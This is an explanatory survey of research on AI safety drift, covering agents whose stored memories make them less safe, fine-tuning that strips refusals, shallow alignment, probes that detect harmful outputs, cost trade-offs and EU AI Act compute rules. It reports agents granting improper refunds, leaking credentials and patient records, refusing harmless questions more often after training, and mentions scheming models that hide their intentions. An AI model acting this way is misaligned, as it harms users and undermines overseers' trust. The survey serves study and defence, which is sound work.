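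In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved stably for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. An office agent that pays invoices could similarly learn to associate fast payment with approval if a supplier thanks it for paying quickly.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that experience from harmless tasks made all seven models they tested less safe. They let agents complete ordinary tasks on simulated websites and store short lessons from them. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, along with the three most relevant lessons. To check whether any longer prompt would have the same effect, they replaced the lessons with extra detail in the instructions. The table shows the share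 of harmful web tasks on which five of the models acted unsafely.

| Model | Before storing lessons | With stored lessons | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length made little difference, so the lessons' content must have caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues read cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that the lessons were mostly about how to get a task done, not when to decline it. Adding lessons about refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse some harmless tasks.

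*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the risk grows as memory fills up. Failures can also accumulate for other reasons. On a mailbox from the energy company Enron, they accumulated even for an agent with no memory, because the e-mails grew more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved the memory after every 200 interactions and tried the same 40 requests on each saved copy. They counted a failure only if the same model handled the request safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored note.

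The researchers tested eight memory designs. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the failure rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that searched widely through old notes, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent notes. In one kind of failure, an assistant answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's records. The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates are far higher than a real office should expect. Failure rates also rose with randomly chosen requests, but they were lower.

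It is still unclear how often agents become less safe in ordinary use. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that finding harmful effects does not establish how common drift is when nobody is attacking the agent. To measure that, researchers would need a stream of harmless tasks, a fixed set of safety tests and a record of which experiences the agent kept and discarded. The studies by Zhao and Al-Tawaha and their colleagues meet some of these requirements, but mostly in simulated settings.

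### Undoing a change

Deleting all the notes restores the original prompt, and therefore the original probabilities for every action. Undoing training requires a saved copy of the old weights. But a company may not want to lose everything its agent has learned about suppliers, and it can be hard to tell which notes to delete when each one is harmless by itself, as in the experiment on web tasks.

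Restoring only the visible instructions may not be enough. In an experiment by Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, an agent's self-description first told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam changed this to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories of users who liked such answers, and then restored the original description. A second model scored how decisive the answers were. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so

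(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used one small model and five tasks, so the exact figure means little. Most of the shift also remained in a follow-up with two other models. But the memory in the follow-up was a fixed set of unrelated technical questions and answers, and the added text alone might have changed the models' replies.

Shortening the context does not reliably reset the model either. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 57 long coding sessions at 169 points where software had condensed the earlier conversation. On average, condensing it barely changed how far the model had drifted from its usual assistant manner. The 23 models in the wider study continued sessions they had not produced, so they might drift differently in their own.

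Agents can also change their own procedures. Shao and colleagues used a program that rearranges a coding agent's steps to improve its test scores. After 20 rounds, the best arrangement had the agent write three solutions and combine them through a selection step. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favored more detailed solutions, including harmful ones. This is best-of-n with a poor measure of quality, but here no person chose the measure.

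### Security engineering or alignment?

Some of this work looks more like security engineering than alignment. Read-only access stops the office agent from paying fraudsters but doesn't change its model, which still proposes ten bad payments a year and would do so in any other software that gave it the same prompt. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer does not guarantee security or protect against scheming, in which a model hides its intentions, because such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox. The software developer Simon Willison doubts that AI-based reviewers can provide good security, since their verdicts aren't deterministic, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections.

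The opposing view attributes an agent's conduct to the whole system. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which it credits to Trivedy, and counts everything except the model as part of the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes an agent as a model operating inside a harness, rather than a model with add-ons. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) argues that the reliability of long-running agents is a property of the full harness, because memory can degrade while the weights stay frozen.

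A test by Al-Tawaha and colleagues supports this second view. They gave coding agents 20 ordinary requests involving files that contained passwords and other credentials. After harmless notes had built up in memory, GPT-5.4 exposed credentials in 10% of the tests on one platform, OpenClaw, and 30% on another, SecLaw. The difference is only four requests, but other models also became less safe as their memories grew. It would make little sense to quote GPT-5.4's rate of exposing credentials without saying what else was in its context.

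The disagreement arises partly because people are discussing different parts of the scaffold. Instructions and memory change what the model reads, and therefore what it proposes, so they belong to alignment as much as a system prompt does. Permissions and sandboxes mainly determine whether a proposal takes effect, so "security engineering" describes them better, though they can also influence later proposals. For example, when Codex's reviewer refuses an action, it gives a reason, which the agent uses to look for a safer way to continue.

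A company therefore has to test its agent with the memory and permissions it will use, and test it again when either changes. If the read-only office agent later gains the power to make payments, the company can't use its record of no fraudulent payments to predict how many it would make. The company would learn more from a log of payments that the model tried to make and the software blocked.

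## Durability and robustness in the two classes

Harmless further training can make a model less safe, much as harmless notes in an agent's memory can. This is awkward for a common assumption about the two classes, that trained behaviour lasts and inference-time guidance is fragile. The assumption treats three different properties as one:

- Durability is how well a behaviour survives later changes to the model or its deployment.
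- Robustness is how well it holds on unusual or hostile inputs when nothing in the system has changed.
- Generalisation is how well it extends to situations that its developers did not train or test for.

A method can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the medical assistant might stay cautious through a year of updates but drop its caution whenever a user insists.

### Safety loss under ordinary fine-tuning

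A company that fine-tunes a model for a new task usually wants the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical examination questions and reading comprehension. They tested each model with harmful requests after every stage. Averaged across the stages, Qwen2.5 7B complied with 36.7% of the requests, up from 2.1% before the fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 44.2%, up from 3.2%.

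Some training examples did much more damage than others. The worst had large gradients, so they changed the weights a lot. Many of these examples paired a harmless prompt with a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. Bach and colleagues therefore discarded the examples with extreme losses and trained on the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median.

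| Model | Harmful compliance after ordinary fine-tuning | With a random fifth of the data | With the selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The random samples rule out the explanation that less training does less harm. Selection also did not reduce ability much. Average scores on the new tasks rose by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.9 for Qwen3, and barely changed for Llama. But selection increased computation by 51%, and compliance rates varied widely from one stage to the next.

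In a separate comparison, Bach and colleagues measured how far the trained models were from their pretrained and aligned versions. After training on high-gradient examples, Qwen2.5 had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the aligned one. After training on moderate-gradient examples, the values were 0.18 and 0.17. The harmful, high-gradient examples had apparently pulled the model back towards its pretrained state.

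### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. An aligned model is elastic if a small amount of later training can return it to roughly its pretrained behaviour.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A token that the model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that fits a dataset well also compresses it well. Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining dataset D₁, a smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a little new data D₃. As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, but the fit to the alignment data deteriorates faster, roughly by the factor

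k = |D₁| / |D₂|

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both springs, and the weaker one stretches further:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

ΔKLᵢ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and dataset i. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, a disturbance that changed the divergence for the pretraining dataset by 0.001 would change the divergence for the alignment dataset by about 1.

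The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The datasets must be independent, and each must follow the same Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed pattern in which a few outcomes have far more probability than the rest. Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation. The new dataset must also be much smaller than the alignment dataset, which must be much smaller than the pretraining dataset. Perhaps the largest simplification is that the model fits all three datasets together. In practice, models are trained on them one after another, and the latest can have an influence out of proportion to its size. The spring law is therefore suggestive, but it can't be used to predict how a particular model will behave.

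The experiments test two consequences, one of which is resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. The team saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, collected answers from each, and trained the versions on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the lower loss may only mean that earlier versions' answers are easier to predict.

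The other consequence is rebound, a pull back towards earlier behaviour. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, as the theory predicts for a model already close to its pretrained state. Among versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, rebound was stronger in the larger ones. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama trained on more pretraining data. Rebound still appeared when the team used DPO for the second stage. It also appeared when they trained on negative film reviews first and positive ones afterwards, so it does not depend on the earlier behaviour being harmful.

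### What makes safety training easier to reverse

The size of the pretraining data is not the only influence. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), the change in a model's safety during fine-tuning has two parts: a push from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe answers never share a next token, the rebound is proportional to

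−p × Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) × Σ bᵢ²

Here p is the probability of a safe answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the next-token probabilities within safe and unsafe answers. A negative value makes the model less safe.

Suppose the medical assistant is safe 90% of the time and opens every safe answer with the same word, while its unsafe answers open with any of four words equally often. The expression is then −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about −0.88. If the safe answers were also split evenly among four opening words, the expression would be −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = −0.2. Varied training answers should therefore make safety last longer.

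The experimental results were consistent with this. Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only harmless instructions. Rebound also occurred in the other direction, with a few steps of harmless training largely repairing models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned.

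Huang and colleagues trained models, reversed the training, and then retrained them, starting the last stage only when a model scored about the same as it had at the outset. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned its behaviour faster, so the reversal had not removed all the effects of that stage. Elasticity alone can't explain this, because models with equal scores should then respond alike. A repaired model can therefore pass every behavioural test and still go wrong again after a few steps of training on bad data, while a model that has lost its safety may recover it quickly. The theory applies to supervised fine-tuning on limited data. The experiments test its predictions but don't measure the two forces directly, and nobody has shown that it holds at the scale of a commercial model.

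### How deep the training goes

The ease of these reversals fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in the 2023 paper *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. The paper's main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a strong instruction-follower. The success of URIAL, which used only a prompt, also supports the hypothesis.

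Critics, including Lambert, object that performance on many tasks keeps rising as developers add fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the matter with a definition. The complexity of a task, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score:

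C(task at score δ | model) = min { length(P) : score(P with the model) ≥ δ }

A program may contain a prompt, training examples or the weights of an adapter, so methods from both classes can be compared by program length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among medium-length ones and adapters among the longest. A program of 4,358 bits, less than a page of text, raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B from under 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics. The critics can still be right about the last few percentage points, which may need far more information.

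After post-training, even very short programs reached nearly the best scores. By this measure, post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the study covered mathematics, translation and instruction-following, so it doesn't show that safety works the same way. The models' post-training had also included data for two of the tests. *Represented but misread* (2026), which altered models' internals at different points in training, further qualifies the finding. It found that post-training had changed the early layers and how a question draws on the text it concerns. This affected the quality of the models' judgements, so post-training changed more than output format.

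For safety, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence about the models of that time. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team started the answers of the base model, which had no safety training, with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the best phrase cut the share from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining text contains many refusals, so a base model continues one as it would any other familiar text.

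Qi and colleagues then compared the tuned and base models token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, which means safety training had mostly changed how the models began their answers.

Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so their examples don't teach the model to stop once it has started. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on what it writes. If it opens with a refusal 9,999 times in 10,000, the reward model scores what follows any other opening only once. Further tuning can undo such shallow training, and hostile inputs can bypass it.

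Shallowness comes from the training data and objective, so developers can reduce it. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, its behaviour changed at later tokens too, and the model often resisted attacks better. Limiting how far fine-tuning could shift the model's first few tokens also helped preserve its safety.

### A check that outlasts the training it relies on

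Any-Depth Alignment, an inference-time method from October 2025, uses shallow training to protect the rest of an answer. In a chat model's input, a short marker shows where the assistant's turn begins. Safety training has taught the model to decide at that marker whether to refuse. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, insert the marker again partway through an answer, so that the model reaches the same decision point with its own text in view. There are two versions:

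1. In the rethinking version, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, copies the unfinished answer and adds the marker. The model writes up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer.
2. In the probe version, the model writes nothing extra. The software takes its activations h at the marker and calculates σ(w · h + b), the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. The numbers w and b come from a simple classifier that the team trained in advance.

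The main test gave each model the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether the system stopped. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, with the range over four sets of requests. The last column covers harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

| System | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
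| Gemma with the deeper training of Qi and colleagues | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% includes only the probe's own false alarms. The probe can't undo a refusal by Gemma, so a user would still see most of the refusals in the 14%. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of answers.

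The near-perfect scores may overstate how well the probe works. The harmful text used to train it and the harmful openings in the test both came from a GPT model that the team had deliberately misaligned, so the probe could have learned something about that model's style. Attacks in which Gemma wrote the harmful text itself provide better evidence. The probe cut the average success rate of four kinds of hostile prompt from more than half to 2%.

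Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models and repeated the test. After 50 steps on harmless instructions, the model with deeper training stopped only 10% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens, down from 90%. After 1,000 steps, the probe still stopped more than 99%. Training on harmful answers did more damage, but the probe still stopped about 90% on Gemma and nearly all on Llama 2. In this comparison, the inference-time safeguard was more durable. Fine-tuning changed what the model wrote but left much of the information about harm in its activations.

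Both versions depend on the underlying model. Rethinking works only as well as the model's own refusals. It raised Claude Sonnet 4 from below 25% to more than 95% on harmful openings of 100 tokens or more, but was much weaker on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The probe did well even there, but it needs access to the activations. It also needs a separate classifier for each model, so a company that replaced its model would have to train the probe again, whereas a filter that reads only text could stay in place.

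### New situations

Neither durability nor robustness guarantees that a behaviour will extend to cases its developers did not foresee. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and training on this point unusually cleanly, because it tests the same safety prompt with and without reinforcement learning. The prompt tells the model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. In training, a simple rule rewarded the model if its decision matched the known nature of the conversation.

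The test attacks spread a harmful request over several messages so that each message looked innocent. The training attacks all drew on one list of harmful behaviours. The tests added a second list and three collections of conversations not used in training, one of them written by people.

| Model | System | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies to attacks written by people | Harmless questions refused |
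|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no safety prompt | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompt only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompt and training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | no safety prompt | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | prompt only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | prompt and training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

Training helped Llama far more than the prompt did, but helped Qwen somewhat less than the prompt did. The benefit of training carried over only partly to unfamiliar attacks, and the trained Llama still gave unsafe replies to about four in ten attacks written by people. Part of the gain came from refusing more often in general rather than from recognising harm better, since both trained models refused at least twice as many harmless questions as the original models.

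These results suggest that training generalises better than inference-time methods, but it can also fall short. In one case, principles taught in midtraining only partly extended to rules missing from the later examples. Inference-time methods also struggle with unfamiliar requests if the model reasons for longer but has no clear rule to apply, or if a reward model misjudges the answers.

### Who can remove a safeguard

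Durability also depends on who might want to remove the safeguard. In a hosted service, the provider keeps the weights and the surrounding software on its own servers. A user can try to persuade the medical assistant to ignore its system prompt, but can't delete the prompt, switch off a filter or stop Any-Depth Alignment from running. The provider can quickly remove any of these, and could also retrain the model.

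Trained refusals can be less safe than an output filter when customers can fine-tune the model. Some providers offer this for hosted models, which lets an outsider change the weights without possessing them. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to produce their misaligned GPT model, which complied with every harmful request in four test sets. Such fine-tuning would not affect a filter that the provider applies to the finished answers.

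The order changes when weights are openly released. Anyone who downloads the medical assistant gets its trained refusals but needs no skill to leave out the prompt, filter or probe. Removing the refusals takes some data, computing power and knowledge, but the experiments on rebound suggest that it may not take much. Zhang and colleagues say that no alignment method, including theirs, can guarantee the safety of a model that the end user controls. Ji and colleagues warn that easier ways to reverse alignment would make open release riskier.

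Timing therefore determines where a safeguard is stored, and so whether copying the weights also copies the safeguard. When a provider replaces its model, inference-time safeguards have the advantage, because the prompt and filters can stay while the caution has to be trained into the new weights. Timing doesn't determine how well a safeguard withstands further tuning, an attack or an unfamiliar question. Varied training answers, deeper refusals and careful selection of later data can all make trained safety last longer, and a probe can keep working after the model has stopped refusing. To find out how durable its assistant's caution is, the medical company would have to fine-tune a copy on ordinary data and test it again with and without the filters.

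## Access, cost and legal responsibility

The medical company can fine-tune a copy of its assistant only if it has the weights or the developer that hosts the model offers fine-tuning. This access often determines which methods a company can use, before it compares their costs. In the European Union, a company that retrains someone else's model heavily enough also takes on legal duties that a company writing a prompt does not.

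### Who can change what

| Who | What they can change | How soon it takes effect | How they can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosting a model | weights, activations, decoding, prompts and filters | almost at once for prompts and filters; days to months for new weights | restore the old prompt, filter or saved weights |
| Business customer | its own system prompt, tools, text filters and number of samples; weights only through the developer's fine-tuning service | almost at once for a prompt; hours or days for fine-tuning | restore the old prompt or go back to the standard model |
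| User | messages, stated preferences and any notes the assistant keeps about them | the next reply | reword the message or delete the notes |
| Holder of open weights | everything, on their own copy | almost at once for a prompt; hours or days for a small adapter | restore their own files; the original developer can't undo anything |

Post-training took about nine days for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, while fine-tuning the small helper models for DExperts took about three minutes. Although new weights are slow to make, a developer can withdraw them quickly by reloading the old ones, if it has kept them.

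A business customer also depends on the developer's decisions. If the developer retires a hosted model, the customer usually loses its fine-tuned version of that model, and it has to test its system prompt again on the next one.

### When tuning pays for itself

Suppose fine-tuning costs T once, and best-of-n generates n − 1 extra answers per request at a cost of c each. After N requests, the extra answers have cost N × (n − 1) × c, so tuning is cheaper once

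N > T / ( (n − 1) × c )

If tuning costs $100,000 (T), each answer costs $0.002 (c) and the untuned model generates 8 answers per request (n), the extra answers cost $0.014 per request, and tuning pays for itself after about 7.1 million requests. A service with a million requests a day reaches that number in about a week, while one with 10,000 a day takes almost two years.

The formula omits several factors, some of which change the break-even point a lot. If scoring costs $0.0005 per answer, each request costs another $0.004 and the break-even point falls to 5.6 million requests. If $30,000 of the tuning budget also pays for a reward model that best-of-n would need, tuning costs only $70,000 more up front and, with scoring included, becomes cheaper after 3.9 million requests.

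Replacing the model, however, favors best-of-8, because a company has to tune each new model, although it can reuse its data. A company that changes models every six months and receives 10,000 requests a day would answer about 1.8 million requests between changes. The extra answers for best-of-8 would cost roughly $26,000 over that period, far less than the $100,000 for tuning. The formula also omits the delay that best-of-8 causes.

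The calculation's largest omission is quality, since it assumes that the tuned model and best-of-8 answer equally well. Moving a model to a KL divergence of 10 with best-of-n sampling takes about 60,000 samples per request, which would cost $120 at these prices, so tuning would pay for itself after about 840 requests. If a careful system prompt were good enough and added $0.0001 to each request, tuning would need a billion requests to pay for itself. It therefore makes sense for a company to try a prompt first, and to compare the cost of tuning only with that of an inference-time method that works well enough.

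### Personalisation

The case for inference-time methods is strongest when every user wants something different, because the company would otherwise have to pay for tuning separately for each person. If a personal adapter costs $10 to train and a decoding method adds $0.002 to each request, the adapter pays for itself after 5,000 requests, which takes someone who asks ten questions a day about 16 months. If the person's preferences change before then, the company has to train another adapter.

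Zhang and colleagues designed Amulet, the decoding method that exaggerates the effect of a stated preference, for this situation. They tested it on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using four question sets with 6,440 questions in total. On average, it outperformed every method they compared it with in 75% of the settings. This figure rose to 100% for its best model and 93.8% for its best preference, or 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

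These percentages count wins without measuring their size. In a quarter of the settings, some other method did at least as well. Zhang and colleagues found a formula that gives the result of each round of optimisation directly, so the repeated rounds add almost no computation. But running the model both with and without the stated preference roughly doubles the computation needed to generate an answer.

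Zhang and colleagues also object that fine-tuning requires developers to specify what users need, which is hard. Amulet leaves that to the user, who may not do it well. A worried patient might ask the medical assistant for reassurance when caution would serve them better. The argument for inference-time methods therefore applies to things that should vary between people, such as length and tone. A rule against recommending dangerous doses is the same for everyone, so the company can spread the cost of training the model to follow it over all its users.

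### How the AI Act counts training compute

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models partly by the amount of computation used to train them. The Act places most duties on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Above 10²³ FLOP, a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

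For many language models, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is between the thresholds.

For the higher threshold, providers have to add up the computation that improves a model's capabilities before deployment.

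| Computation | Does it count towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data | yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Training models whose weights the developer then merges | yes |
| Training a reward model | no |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | no |
| Evaluations and safety tests | no |
| Answering users after deployment | no |

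In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts towards the training total. Rejection sampling therefore adds to the total, while the same sampling and scoring in best-of-n adds nothing if the best answer goes to a user. This closely matches the division between training-time and inference-time methods. The exemption for teacher models fits the division less well, because a developer that trains ten specialist models and distils them into one student can apparently leave out the specialists' training, even though much of the student's ability comes from them.

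The Commission will not accept the argument that a model falls outside the systemic-risk class because its provider has mitigated the risks, whether by training the model to refuse requests or by adding filters. Once the model is classified, the provider can use either kind of safeguard to meet its duties.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

If a provider retrains its own model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model at a later point in its lifecycle. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

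Few companies come close to that. Since the number of parameters stays the same, a company modifying Olmo 3 would have to train it on about 1.8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If the medical company fine-tuned it on a million answers of 500 tokens each, it would use about 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of that amount. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of the threshold for that type of model, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

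A modifier that qualifies has to document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a hosted model is fine-tuned. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the modification, so a hospital that uses a developer's fine-tuning service might not count.

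Prompts, runtime steering and longer reasoning use no training compute, so they can't meet the one-third test. Saving a steering vector in the weights does change the model, but averaging some activations takes too little compute to meet the test. The Act's test depends on how much training someone did, while the technical division depends only on whether the weights changed. Most fine-tuning changes the weights but, like a system prompt, doesn't meet the legal test.

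Companies that use only inference-time methods can still have legal duties. If the hospital builds the model into a product and puts the product on the EU market, it may be the provider of an AI system, and the Act has separate requirements for AI systems.

The one-third test is a poor guide to changes in safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The guidelines allow for this to some extent, since the underlying standard includes a significant change in systemic risk and the European Commission promises to assess individual cases. But the Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

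The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

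### What compute thresholds miss

The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and data from Anthropic and OpenAI support this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for limits on AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

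These comparisons count against measures that stop at pretraining, but they are weaker evidence against the AI Act's total, which includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan's compute figures are more of a problem for that total. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which Kaplan credits to better algorithms. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed threshold will correspond to increasingly capable models. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Kaplan's figure includes post-training, though a reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

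According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish concludes that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone would miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵, the AI Act's threshold, for rules on large developers. David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden smaller developers. He argues that the cutoff is about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). By Anthropic's figures, many of its own models used less than ten times the cutoff.

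A lower threshold would still exclude computation at inference. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one. A billion answers from Olmo 3, with 16,000 tokens of reasoning each, would take about as much computation as its whole pretraining. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A limit on training could similarly push them towards longer reasoning at inference.

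Anthropic proposes basing limits on several measures together, including what finished models can do in tests, how well they can evade monitoring, and AI's share of the work of developing new models. Capability tests can detect gains from reasoning, prompts and tools, but only if evaluators give the model as much time and the same software as its users will.
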